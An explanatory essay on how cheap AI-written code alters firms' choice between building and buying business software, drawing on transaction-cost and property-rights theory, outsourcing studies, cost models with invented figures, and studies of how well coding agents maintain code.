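# How cheap AI-built software changes what firms make and buy, and how far it makes them depend on a few model providers

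## What decides whether a firm makes its software or buys it?

A make-or-buy decision is a firm's choice between producing something itself and purchasing it from a supplier. Firms regularly face this choice over the software that keeps their accounts, pays their staff, tracks their stock and records their dealings with customers. Since the 2000s, most have bought, and increasingly rented, standard products from specialist vendors. AI systems that write software have now made it much cheaper for firms to build their own. The S&P index of software and services companies fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026. Klotz, in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), attributes the fall to investors' expectation that customers would start building for themselves.

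The price of writing code is only part of the decision, though. Economists have studied why firms make some things and buy others since the 1930s, and much of their explanation concerns costs that aren't included in listed prices.

### The cost of using a market

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices can steer people and materials to where they are most valuable, and independent individuals could do every task under separate contracts. Inside a firm, a worker usually changes departments because a manager orders it, not because relative prices have changed. Coase's explanation was that using a market has costs beyond the price itself, because a buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A long contract saves some of this work, but the further ahead buyers look, the less they can specify what they will want the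 supplier to do. Employment avoids this problem by leaving the details open. For a wage, the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits, and the employer decides on the directions later.

Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs, on top of the price, of finding a supplier, agreeing terms, checking performance and settling disputes. A firm can avoid these costs by producing things itself, but Coase argued that management is costly too, which is why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. As a firm takes on more activities, each further one tends to cost more to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where to put their people and equipment. So a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it. Because the rule applies to each additional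 transaction, a retailer with good programmers may write its own stock-forecasting tool and still buy its word processor.

The argument has a weakness, which Oliver Williamson, who built most of the later theory, acknowledged in his Nobel lecture. After the fact, someone can always find a transaction cost to explain any arrangement. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, wanted to make predictions, so he needed to know which transactions go well in a market and which go badly. His theory rests on three attributes. Asset specificity is how much value an investment loses when it is moved from one trading relationship to another. A month of training on one vendor's software loses much of its value with another vendor, for example, while a laptop is worth about the same in any office. Uncertainty is how hard it is to foresee what the buyer will need and put it in a contract. Frequency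 is how often the transaction recurs, which matters because a standing in-house team is an expensive way to do a one-time job.

Asset specificity is the main factor in whether a firm makes or buys. When assets are generic, a simple contract is enough because a dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere. As specific investments build up, buyer and supplier come to depend on each other. If something unforeseen then happens that the contract does not cover, the stakes are large and each side has a reason to stop cooperating. Williamson predicts that in such cases the advantage shifts towards production under one management.

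Williamson (1991), in *Comparative Economic Organization*, distinguished three forms of governance: market, hybrid and hierarchy. In software, a monthly subscription to a standard video-call product is close to a pure market purchase. A firm whose own programmers write and maintain its pricing system relies on hierarchy. Hybrids fall in between, such as a five-year partnership in which a contractor and its customer develop a system together. A hybrid has weaker incentives than a market but better coordination, though less than a single management can impose. Klotz would also put building with AI in this middle group.

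### Hold-up, step by step

Specific assets carry a risk of hold-up, in which one party makes an investment that is worth little elsewhere and the other then demands better terms. The example below, a software purchase with made-up figures, shows how this happens.

A wholesaler wants a system to run its purchasing and warehouses. Three vendors offer comparable products at $200,000 a year, on three-year terms. The wholesaler has a strong bargaining position at this point, because a vendor that asks for more will lose the sale. The wholesaler picks one product and spends $600,000 putting it into use. Its staff clean and load the data, rewrite the warehouse procedures to match the software, connect it to the accounts and learn to use it.

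Three years later the contract comes up for renewal. The two rivals still charge $200,000 a year, but moving to either would mean redoing most of the fitting. Some of the earlier work, such as the cleaned data, would carry over and save $150,000. The wholesaler would have to spend the other $450,000 again. Switching would therefore cost $600,000 in fees over the new three-year term plus $450,000 in repeated work, or $1,050,000 in total. The vendor can make the same estimate, so it asks for $340,000 a year, or $1,020,000 over the term. Staying is $30,000 cheaper, so the wholesaler renews and pays $420,000 more than in the first term for the same software.

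*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) defines the sum at stake as the difference between an asset's value in the current relationship and its value in the next best use. In the paper's example, the owner of a printing press prints for a publisher at $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and if the owner moved it elsewhere it would fetch the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The remaining $3,000 is a quasi-rent, the amount the installed press earns beyond what it would take to keep it where it is. But a second publisher would pay up to $3,500 a day for the press at its present site, so the first publisher can capture only about $2,000 a day before the owner does better by changing customers.

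The same subtraction works for the wholesaler. Its asset is the fitting work, which cost $600,000. Of that, $150,000 worth would still be usable with another vendor, so the current vendor can extract at most the remaining $450,000 at renewal. Klein and colleagues stress that this doesn't require a monopoly. Three vendors competed for the contract and all three are still in business, but the chosen vendor gained market power only after the wholesaler had committed itself.

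In the press example the customer squeezes the supplier, but a supplier can also squeeze a customer. A newspaper that misses a day's edition loses that day's sales for good, so a press owner who threatens to stop printing has strong bargaining power even if a court would eventually rule against him. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who plan further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country, generally did not. Magazines fell in between and mostly used outside printers on long contracts. The pattern fits the theory well, but the three economists chose these cases to illustrate their argument, not to test it. Payroll software is time-sensitive like the newspaper press, because staff expect their wages on a fixed day.

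A buyer that sees hold-up coming can protect itself, but each protection has a drawback. It can insist on a long contract with a price cap, but the vendor still controls much that a contract describes badly, such as how fast its support staff respond or which features remain in the basic plan. The buyer can also trust the vendor to care about future business, and Klein and colleagues think much of the protection in practice comes from this informal guarantee. It can fit the product less closely to its own processes and keep an alternative ready, but then it loses some of the benefit even if the vendor would never have raised the price. Finally, it can own the software outright. The argument for ownership assumes, as Klein and colleagues state openly, that as assets become more specific, the costs of contracting generally rise by more than the costs of running the activity inside the firm.

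### Why it matters who owns the code

When a firm brings an activity in-house, the people involved are often the same as before and can still bargain with one another, so it is not obvious why this would cure hold-up. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that integration changes who owns the assets. No contract covers every eventuality, and the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Hart and John Moore extended this answer in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990).

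Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm could spend $100,000 of staff time working out improvements to a planning tool that would be worth $160,000 to it, and that its contract with the vendor doesn't cover improvements. If the vendor owns the code, the firm needs the vendor's agreement to add them, and the two bargain only after the firm has spent the $100,000. They split the $160,000 evenly. Expecting to get back only $80,000, the firm never begins. If the firm owns the code, it keeps the whole $160,000 and goes ahead. But the vendor's programmers have ideas too, and when the firm owns the code, the vendor must share the gains from them, so it invests less. Ownership should therefore go to the side whose investment adds more. Hart and Moore applied this reasoning to larger groups of people and assets, and one of their results is that assets that are useless apart should have a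 single owner.

Williamson's theory differs from the property-rights models partly in when the damage occurs. In those models, the two sides bargain smoothly to an efficient deal once the gap in the contract appears, but the damage has already happened because they didn't make some investments earlier. Williamson puts the main damage later, in the haggling and failed adaptation that follow when circumstances change. His Nobel lecture places property-rights theory among the theories of incentives before the fact and his own among theories of governance after it. He also doubts that renegotiation is costless in real contracts, and people who have been through a dispute over a late software project will probably agree.

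For software, however, Williamson's account is useful for examining how closely a system is tailored to the firm and how often its requirements will change. Grossman and Hart's helps with questions of control, such as who may alter the code, copy it or switch it off. A customer who rents software usually has none of these rights, however good the price.

### What studies of outsourcing found

Researchers have tested these ideas on information systems for decades, mostly by studying outsourcing, in which a firm pays an outside provider to develop or run its systems. *A review of the IT outsourcing literature* (Lacity, Khan and Willcocks, 2009) drew practical lessons from 191 articles. According to Klotz, it found that asset specificity, strategic importance and environmental uncertainty were the most robust predictors of whether firms outsource work or keep it in-house. Later counts by the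 same research group make this finding hard to accept, though it would clearly support Williamson if it held.

In *Beyond transaction cost economics*, Lacity, Willcocks and Khan (2011) gathered 73 findings from 31 articles that had applied transaction cost economics to IT outsourcing. Only 49% supported the theory. Support was slightly higher when the theory was used to advise firms on what they ought to do (54%) than when it was used to predict what they would do (47%). Because a test can also find no clear effect, guessing would not be expected to score 50%, but 49% is still weak support for the leading theory in the field. Karimi-Alaghehband and colleagues also found mixed results and wanted researchers to apply the theory more faithfully. Lacity and her co-authors replied that it was too simple for the subject.

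In 2017 Lacity, Yan and Khan, in *Review of 23 Years of Empirical Research on Information Technology Outsourcing Decisions*, combined 1,170 findings published up to the end of 2014, of which 540 concerned the decision itself. They listed a factor only if researchers had examined it at least five times and at least 60% of the results agreed. Twenty-two factors qualified, among them these:

| Factor | Outsourcing is | Findings that agree |
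|---|---|---|
| Wish to reduce costs | more likely | 47 of 50 |
| Wish for the provider's skills | more likely | 23 of 25 |
| Wish to focus on core activities | more likely | 23 of 25 |
| High transaction costs | less likely | 11 of 13 |
| System critical to the business | less likely | 12 of 17 |
| Good past record of the firm's own IT department | less likely | 11 of 16 |
| Fear of losing control | less likely | 7 of 9 |
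| Complex service | less likely | 5 of 6 |
| Service tightly coupled to other work | less likely | 5 of 5 |

Asset specificity is not among the 22. Uncertainty qualifies only for a separate list on how outsourcing turned out, where 14 of 20 findings linked it to worse results. Many articles had tested the theory, so asset specificity seems more likely to be missing because of mixed results than because of too few studies. Part of the idea may be covered under other names. A service that is tightly coupled to the rest of a firm's work is hard to detach, which is close to what Williamson had in mind, though the evidence for this is only five findings.

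These counts show how often studies agreed, not how large an effect was, and the rows on motives record only what firms wanted from outsourcing. Hiring a provider to run a data centre also differs somewhat from subscribing to a finished product. The broad picture is still believable. Firms outsourced to save money and to get skills they lacked, and they kept work in-house when it was critical, complicated or closely tied to everything else they did.

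### Why firms came to rent, and what coding agents are

Software as a service, or SaaS, appealed to both of the leading motives. The customer pays a subscription, often priced per user, and the vendor runs the software on its own machines, repairs it and keeps it legally compliant. The vendor can spread these costs over many customers, which a firm building for itself cannot do. Buying a standard product also keeps transaction costs low at first, because other customers have already found many of its faults.

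Whether firms built or bought software depended partly on its type. Klotz describes a scheme from the research company Gartner that many IT departments use to sort their applications. Systems of record hold a firm's authoritative data, such as its accounts or payroll. They change slowly and must meet strict legal requirements, and firms have mostly bought them. Short-lived experimental tools are well suited to building. In between are systems that support whatever a firm does differently from its competitors. Under the resource-based view, a separate theory of management, a firm may do well to build these even when buying is cheaper, because a competitor can buy the same product.

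Williamson's theory points towards firms making their own systems of record, because a firm that has run its accounts on one product for ten years has made about as specific an investment as exists in software. Firms bought these systems anyway, most plausibly because vendors could produce them so much more cheaply that customers accepted the risk of hold-up. If so, that risk carries more weight in the decision when the vendors' cost advantage shrinks.

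Coding agents may be shrinking it. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a description of what a program should do, then plans, writes and tests the code, fixing what fails, with little human intervention. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every agent runs on an AI model. The companies that develop these models and sell access to them are called model providers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the most prominent. Some companies that sell agents train their own models, while others use a model provider's. Providers measure and price the use of a model in tokens, small units of text that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. They generally charge for both the text a model reads and the text it writes, so an agent that rereads a large program many times can be expensive to run.

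Firms may not make more software and buy less, because AI could also make buying cheaper. In a 1937 footnote about the telephone, Coase wrote that most inventions change both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of using the market, and that whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost falls further. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to become good at the tasks that make markets expensive: learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that suppliers keep to them. (Amazon employs one of the five economists.) The wholesaler could have an agent write its warehouse system, but it could also have agents compare forty vendors, bargain with them and handle much of the move from one to another, so that leaving a vendor would cost less than $450,000.

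## How does cheap code change the calculation?

Vendors can spread the cost of a program over thousands of customers because another copy costs almost nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor has spent $6 million on a product with 1,000 customers, which comes to $6,000 each. One customer uses only a tenth of the features and could write them itself for $600,000, but that is still $594,000 more than its share of the vendor's cost.

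Now suppose coding agents cut the cost of writing code by 90% for everyone. The vendor's cost per customer falls to $600 and the firm's own cost falls to $60,000. The vendor is still a hundred times cheaper, but the gap has shrunk from $594,000 to $59,400. A vendor's price also has to cover sales staff, support and profit, and a standard product rarely fits a firm perfectly. These drawbacks of buying can easily exceed the new gap, though they would seldom add up to the old one. Klotz likewise expects the vendor's advantage to survive but to matter less as the absolute cost of an alternative falls.

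### What the comparison includes

A firm has to compare more than development costs. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, write out what belongs on each side over a chosen number of months. For buying, the total is:

Cost of buying = Σp + I + A + S

Here p is the monthly price, and Σ adds it up over the whole period. I is the cost of connecting the product to the firm's other systems, and A is the cost of administering it. S is the cost of lock-in, which means staying with a supplier because changing would cost more than a better offer would save. The extra $420,000 that the wholesaler paid at renewal could be counted under either p or S, but not both.

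For building, the total is:

Cost of building = B + V + M + Σ(h + m) + λF

B is the cost of writing the software, V is the cost of verifying that it works, and M is the cost of moving data and users over from the old system. After that, the monthly costs are h for hosting and m for maintenance. The last term, λF, is the expected cost of failures. B and V include the cost of the tokens a coding agent uses to write and test the program. If the finished program calls an AI model, h includes those monthly charges.

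Malo and colleagues expect more capable agents to lower B. They leave open whether V, m and λF will fall too, and they don't estimate any of the terms. They also include no failure term for buying. Rented software fails too, so a fair comparison would count only the difference in expected failures between building and buying.

They use these totals to define a "substitution frontier", the set of tasks for which building software is a credible alternative to buying it. A task qualifies if the cost of building, adjusted for hard-to-price factors such as convenience, control and trust, is less than the cost of buying. The adjustment can favour either option, and the home-built tool has to meet a standard the firm would accept. The comparison covers the work one customer needs done rather than the whole product, so a product may be replaceable for some firms but not others. A firm that only crops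 pictures, removes backgrounds and exports files can do without most of a professional image editor, but a design studio can't.

A direct test would set the task and acceptance standard before an agent starts, then record every cost for as long as the tool is in use. Malo and colleagues describe such a test but did not run it. Until someone does, we have to use invented numbers to show how the terms interact.

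### A five-year example

A firm rents a program for $60,000 a year, or $300,000 over five years. Before coding agents, writing its own version would have cost $600,000, plus $150,000 a year to run and maintain it. Agents cut the cost of writing and checking it to $60,000. The table leaves out failures, integration and lock-in.

| Option | Initial cost | Yearly cost | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
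| Buy | none | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Build without agents | $600,000 | $150,000 | $1,350,000 |
| Build with agents, upkeep unchanged | $60,000 | $150,000 | $810,000 |
| Build with agents, upkeep halved | $60,000 | $75,000 | $435,000 |
| Build with agents, upkeep cut by 80% | $60,000 | $30,000 | $210,000 |
| Buy after the vendor cuts its price | none | $40,000 | $200,000 |

A 90% cut in the cost of writing the program is not enough to make building worthwhile. Even if upkeep also halves, to $75,000 a year, building costs $135,000 more than renting over five years. Renting would be cheaper even if the code were free, because five years of upkeep would cost $375,000, compared with $300,000 in rent. Building and renting cost the same when upkeep is $48,000 a year, since $60,000 plus five times $48,000 is $300,000. Agents would therefore have to cut upkeep by 68% before the firm had a reason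 to build. If upkeep falls to $30,000 a year, building saves $90,000.

But the vendor can respond by lowering its price. At $40,000 a year, renting costs $200,000 and is again cheaper than building, by $10,000, and the break-even upkeep drops to $28,000. The firm has then saved $100,000 without writing any software. Malo and colleagues expect this pressure on prices to appear before vendors lose many sales, so a count of cancelled subscriptions would not show it.

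It is less clear that vendors will cut prices. They have the same coding agents as their customers, but Klotz thinks they are more likely to spend the savings on new AI features than to pass them on. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, point out that such features also cost the vendor something each time a customer uses them, because the vendor has to pay for running a model. Ordinary software costs almost nothing per extra use. A vendor that fills its product with AI may therefore have less room to cut its price than the falling cost of code suggests. (Klein and Wieczorek founded a company, Mantix, that sells infrastructure for AI agents in businesses.)

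### Does upkeep get cheaper too?

Software engineers have long assumed that operating, maintaining, extending and retiring a program account for 60 to 80% of its lifetime cost. Klotz traces this rule of thumb to books from 1980, 1981 and 2002, and notes that some estimates go as low as 40%. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents maintain code, still cites the same range from what it calls classic literature. Klotz's oldest source dates from a time when people wrote every line of code and firms mostly ran their programs on their own machines.

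The rule describes shares of total cost, which change when one part gets cheaper. If it still held, free code would save a firm at most the 20 to 40% of the total that it spends on development. In the five-year example, however, upkeep makes up 56% of the cost of building without agents. When agents write the program and upkeep halves, its share rises to 86%, although the firm spends $375,000 less on it.

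The 60 to 80% also covers different kinds of work. Adding a feature to an existing program counts as upkeep, but much of that work is writing new code, which agents should make cheaper just as they did the first version. Klotz expects moderate savings overall. Agents can take over routine bug fixes, monitoring and repeated testing, while security oversight, quality control and adapting to new requirements still need people. Using and supervising the models also adds costs.

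Some of the best results in 2026 come from Spotify. According to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, its code had been growing seven times faster than its number of engineers, and developers were spending a growing share of their time on upgrades, security patches and moves to new interfaces. The company built an internal agent, Honk, to do this work. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that Honk was producing 1,000 accepted code changes every ten days. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how a team used Honk to move thousands of users of its datasets to new versions, saving an estimated ten weeks of engineering time. Anthropic's *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK* puts the saving on complex migrations at up to 90% of engineering time.

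Anthropic sells the tools that Honk uses, and "up to" describes the best case. Migrations also suit agents unusually well, because the same change recurs in thousands of places. Spotify already had systems for changing many programs at once. A wholesaler with one warehouse system has neither advantage, and the system's upkeep is more likely to consist of small, varied requests.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 open-source projects, following each file for at least six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the human files, though the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Changes to the agents' files were also smaller. The most common reason for changing an agent's file was to add a feature, which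 accounted for 22% of changes, compared with 12% for bug fixes. In the human files, bug fixes were the most common reason, at 17%.

Sawada and colleagues warn that people may leave agents' files alone because they find them hard to understand or because nobody uses them, so this may not be good news for a firm that wants to build. They also found that human developers made 83% of the later changes to the agents' files. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers identified agents by the account that submitted a change. A developer who had an agent write a fix and submitted it under their own name counted as human. The agents in the study also date from late 2024 to mid-2025.

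Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 open-source projects. Agents made the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once starting from the original developers' code and once from the agents' own code for the earlier steps. Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own work, across 1,996 such pairs covering five coding systems and two AI models. When success also required all the earlier changes to keep working, the success rate was 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own.

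Inherited errors seem to have caused more of the trouble than untidy code. In two-thirds of the cases, the agents' code was already failing tests of earlier changes when the next task began, and the next agent almost never repaired it. Only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. Where the inherited code passed all its tests, agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code. The agents had no access to the tests that Pan and colleagues used to judge them, so they often had no way to detect that something had broken.

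This result suggests that a firm should give its agents tests to run. In Malo's terms, a firm that spends more on verification at the start may pay less for maintenance afterwards. The projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, which is a plausible size for an internal tool. Neither AI model was among the most capable available by the time the paper appeared in October 2026, so the failure rates are probably worse than a firm would see with the best agents. The test measured only how well agents can maintain code written by agents, not whether a person could take it over.

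Other work suggests that results worsen over longer periods. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which agents worked through 98 linked stages of a project and their pass rate fell from 80% to 38%. Sawada and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which projects that adopted agents sped up at first but ended with code that was 41% more complex. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), the plan for a large study that has not yet reported results, describes the long-term effect of agents on maintainability as largely unexplored.

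The five-year example depends on the yearly bill for a business tool, which none of these studies recorded. Spotify's experience makes an 80% cut in upkeep believable where the work is repetitive and the firm has good tests. If a firm has an agent write a program and checks it only lightly, even a 50% cut looks optimistic.

### Klotz's four types of application

The answer also depends on what the software does. Klotz sorts business applications into four common types, based on how complex they are, how specific they are to one firm and how heavily the law regulates them.

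| Type | Examples | Complexity | Specificity | Regulation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity utilities | Simple dashboards, basic workflow tools | Low | Low | Low | Build by default |
| Differentiating custom applications | Customer-facing features, the firm's own analytics | Low to medium | High | Low to medium | Consider building first |
| Regulated standard applications | Health records, financial reporting | Medium | Low | High | Buy by default |
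| Mission-critical systems of record | Core banking, central accounting and planning systems | High | Medium to high | High | Keep buying, build only add-ons |

Agents are well suited to writing commodity utilities, which are small, easy to specify and similar to a great deal of existing code. Klotz expects agents to make these tools so cheap to write that a subscription is no longer worth paying for. That conclusion is a little surprising, because Williamson's theory favours buying generic products, but Klotz bases it on production cost. The argument is convincing for a tool that hardly ever changes. If a utility needs regular upkeep, though, a vendor can spread the cost over a very large number of customers, and competition should keep the price low.

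The case for building is stronger for applications that set a firm apart from its competitors, because Williamson's theory and the low cost of code both favor it. Agents can cheaply turn precise requirements into custom software, but they help less when the requirements are unspoken, contradictory or still changing. Klotz also notes that if every firm can cheaply build custom software, owning some no longer gives a firm an advantage. Any lasting advantage would have to come from directing and checking agents better than competitors do.

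Firms keep buying regulated standard applications from vendors because of the evidence that regulators demand. European rules for banks, critical infrastructure and medical devices require documentation and certification that established vendors have spent years preparing. A firm that built its own version would have to produce all of this just for itself, and it would gain little from a custom product because its requirements are much the same as other firms'.

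For mission-critical systems of record, complexity and deep links to other systems add to the regulatory burden. Klotz thinks a firm can still keep the vendor's core and build its own modules around it. For all four verdicts, he adds that a firm without people who can direct agents and judge their output should not build at all, however favourable the other factors are.

Klotz reached these verdicts by reasoning and did not test them on real decisions. He acknowledges that different weights could change the answers for applications near a boundary.

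### Paying a vendor to carry the risk

*Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?*, an article from the business school INSEAD, gives another reason to expect firms to keep buying software. Large companies that rent security or personnel software also pay for certifications, compliance with data-protection law and someone to hold responsible when data leaks. If they build the same software with a general-purpose AI tool, they have no vendor to sue. Klotz adds that companies that sell AI coding tools explicitly disclaim responsibility for whether the code is correct or lawful, so the firm that commissions the code bears the consequences if it fails.

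In the five-year example, this could easily change the result. With upkeep at $30,000 a year, building was $90,000 cheaper than renting at the original price. If building raised the chance of a $2 million data leak over the five years by five percentage points, the expected loss would rise by $100,000, which is more than the $90,000 saved.

How much risk a vendor takes on depends on the contract. If the contract limits damages to one year's fees, the firm can recover at most $60,000 of the loss from a $2 million leak. In that case, the stronger argument in the INSEAD article is that a vendor can spread the cost of good security and compliance over thousands of customers. Vendors have long spread the cost of code in the same way. A specialist security team may make a leak less likely, which benefits customers even if the contract promises them very little.

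Klein and Wieczorek calculate the cost of software that acts on its own as the cost of computing plus the expected loss from errors, which is the probability of an error multiplied by the damage it does. In an invented example, an agent pays invoices at a computing cost of 10 cents each, and one payment in 10,000 goes wrong and costs $50,000. The expected loss is $5 per invoice, fifty times the cost of computing. Klein and Wieczorek call this expected loss a permanent floor under the cost of automated work. "Permanent" seems too strong, since a tenfold drop in the error rate would cut the loss to 50 cents. Cheaper computing alone, however, would hardly lower the total.

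They also expect some firms to specialise in accepting responsibility for work done by AI systems. If such a market developed, a firm could build its own software and pay another company to audit it and cover any losses. It would then no longer need to rent software to transfer the risk.

The argument about risk supports Klotz's verdict that firms should buy regulated applications and systems of record, but it complicates his category of utilities. Even a simple dashboard may display customers' names and payment details, and a mistake in its access controls can then do as much damage as one in the main database. A firm applying his scheme would do well to check which data a tool can reach before deciding that it carries little risk.

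### What better agents change

Klotz describes agents as they were in early 2026, and some of his evidence is older. For example, he cites a 2024 finding by Tihanyi and colleagues that over 62% of programs written by language models had exploitable weaknesses. Agents have improved considerably since then. Using data from the evaluation group METR, Malo and colleagues calculate that the length of software task that leading agents complete half the time has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. Length here means the time a skilled person would need.

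In May 2026, *SaaSBench*, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tested agents on building and deploying complete business systems from scratch. Even the strongest agents struggled, especially with long-range planning and with coordinating the parts of a system. By October, nine recent models scored between 86% and 92% on Vibe Code Bench, which gives agents up to five hours to build a web application from a short description. The results are not comparable, because Vibe Code Bench sets smaller tasks in a prepared environment and does not measure security, integration with other systems or continued operation. But the later scores show that writing a modest application from scratch, which is what most utilities require, is now largely solved.

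Between September 30 and October 7, 2026, Craft suite developers started 12 open-source applications aimed at replacing large products such as Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. In 12 days of public development, the suite reached 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61% of the recorded changes credited an AI tool. But in the project's own plans, the applications had a median rating of 50% ready for real work, and all were labelled alpha or earlier. Much of the remaining work was making the code dependable.

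Better agents therefore strengthen Klotz's verdicts on utilities and custom applications. They do less to weaken his case for buying regulated standard software, which rests mainly on certification and liability. Systems of record are harder to judge. Firms buy them partly because they are complex, but agents can increasingly handle that complexity, and owning them reduces the risk of hold-up. If agents also learned to produce the evidence that auditors require, firms might have more reason to build these systems than the generic regulated ones. For now, a failure in its core ledger would cost a bank far more than it could save on subscriptions.

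### Agents make buying cheaper as well

So far agents have mostly lowered the cost of building, but Shahidi and colleagues give reasons why they could lower the cost of buying too. Because a human negotiator's time is expensive, buyers approach a few vendors and then settle. An agent mainly costs computing power, so it can start months before a contract expires and bargain with many vendors at once. Agents could also make sense of the complicated price plans that some sellers profit from because customers choose badly.

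If agents make it easier to leave a vendor, they also weaken one of the main reasons for owning software. Suppose agents could convert the wholesaler's data, rebuild the connections and retrain staff for $100,000 instead of $450,000. The most its vendor could extract at renewal would also fall to $100,000, even if the wholesaler never considered building its own software.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect frictions to reduce these gains. When everyone can send requests with almost no effort, recipients get more than they can handle, as employers have with AI-written job applications. Software vendors might respond by ignoring requests for quotes or charging for them. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Many economists once predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences between sellers of the same goods, but it mostly didn't.

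Klein and Wieczorek focus on integration, which means getting programs from different suppliers to work together. If every program needs its own link to every other, 20 programs need 190 links. If they all follow a shared standard, such as the Model Context Protocol that Anthropic published in 2024, each needs only one link, or 20 in total. Agents can also write the links and repair them when a supplier changes something. A firm could then combine many small specialist services and would have less need for one large product or for its own programmers.

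Whether this works depends on how hard the results are to check. In Klein and Wieczorek's model, checking a task that involves k suppliers costs

bk^γ + dqk²

where b and d are constants and q is the share of suppliers whose results have to agree with one another. The exponent γ is below 1 if the firm can reuse the same tests for many suppliers. Take nine suppliers, set b and d to 1 and γ to 0.5, all invented values. If each result can stand on its own, q is zero and checking costs 3 units. If a third of the suppliers have to agree with one another, the second term adds 27 units and the total is 30.

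The model therefore favours outside specialists for work such as research, drafting or sorting support requests, where people can review each result separately and undo mistakes, but not for settling payments or keeping a central ledger, where many entries must match exactly. Klein and Wieczorek also expect systems of record to remain expensive to leave, because moving one involves reconciling old data, changing everything that depends on the system and satisfying auditors. Their evidence that integration has become cheaper is anecdotal so far, and they chose the form of the equation for convenience.

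Their other condition is how fast knowledge in a field changes. A specialist can track changes in the law once for hundreds of clients, while a firm with its own tool has to do that work itself. Cheap code doesn't remove this advantage. In fields such as medicine, law and compliance, they expect it to outweigh the effect of AI making large organisations easier to run. Where knowledge is stable, as in logistics or routine transaction processing, they expect larger and more integrated firms. They also accept that agents can shift the decision towards building when the tool is narrow, since a firm can now write one for a temporary need and then discard it.

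*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives more weight to the cost of managing work inside the firm, though its argument is still theoretical. Coase saw rising management costs as a limit on a firm's size. AI agents can pass information to one another almost instantly, and their designers can try to build them so that they don't shirk. If that lowers the cost of managing many different activities, firms may take on work that they used to leave to specialists, including writing and running software. The paper cites a model in which many specialised firms suddenly give way to a few that operate across many industries.

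The choice between building and buying a program depends largely on who can maintain it more cheaply and how much harm a mistake would do. Payroll rules change often and apply to many employers, so a vendor can follow them once for all its customers, and an error means unpaid staff or a fine. For payroll, agents are likely to help a firm mainly by comparing vendors and making it easier to switch. A tool that forecasts a retailer's stock depends on that retailer's own shops and habits. It needs changing mostly when the business changes, and staff can overrule a bad forecast before they place an order. The retailer therefore has much more to gain from having an agent write this tool, provided that someone on its staff can tell a good forecast from a bad one.

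## Are firms replacing vendors with software they build?

A retailer that could have an agent write its forecasting tool may never get round to it, and a retailer that does write one may keep paying for its old subscription. Reports that firms are "replacing" vendors often mix up four things: the capacity to build software, the software firms have created, the purchases they have decided against and the subscriptions they have cancelled. Capacity and creation take no money from a vendor by themselves. A cancellation does, and the vendor can count it. A vendor also loses revenue when a firm decides against buying, but it may never find out. SaaStr's *We Vibe Coded Our Own AI VP of Marketing* describes how SaaStr, which publishes for the software industry, built its own versions of two products, at a cost to the two vendors of about $20,000 each. ("Vibe coding" means producing software by describing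 it to an AI system, often without reading the code.)

In October 2026, Malo and colleagues assembled the broadest public evidence on these questions, comparing trends in model tests, public code, installations, national accounts and surveys. Their data don't track individual customers from finishing a tool to paying a vendor less, so they can't estimate how often customers replace vendors with software they build.

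### Building has become easier and more common

AI models can complete much longer software tasks than they could in 2023. In METR's data, GPT-4, released that year, completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 4 minutes. The best model in the series, from April 2026, had the same success rate on tasks that take 17.4 hours, though METR's measurements are reliable only up to 16 hours. Most firms would want a higher success rate, and at 80% the same model managed only 3.1-hour tasks. METR no longer updates the series, and models have improved since. Prices have also fallen. The cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the exercises in Aider, a coding test, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later.

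People are also creating more software. Programmers publish reusable code in public registries, and Malo and colleagues counted the new packages in four of them, including those for the programming languages Python and Rust. The number of new Python packages grew by 26% a year before ChatGPT appeared, by 1% a year from then until January 2025, and by 23% a year afterwards. For Rust, growth went from 39% to 19% and then to 123%. They chose February 2025 as the second turning point because Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code that month. When they moved it by up to six months either way, growth still sped up, but the best-fitting date was August 2024 for Python and August 2025 for Rust. Claude Code can't explain a change that began six months before its release, so something else probably contributed, at least for Python.

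Other counts show the same trend. In September 2026, developers credited an AI tool in 16.46 million public code changes, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. This count misses the many developers who use AI tools without crediting them, and copied projects can inflate it.

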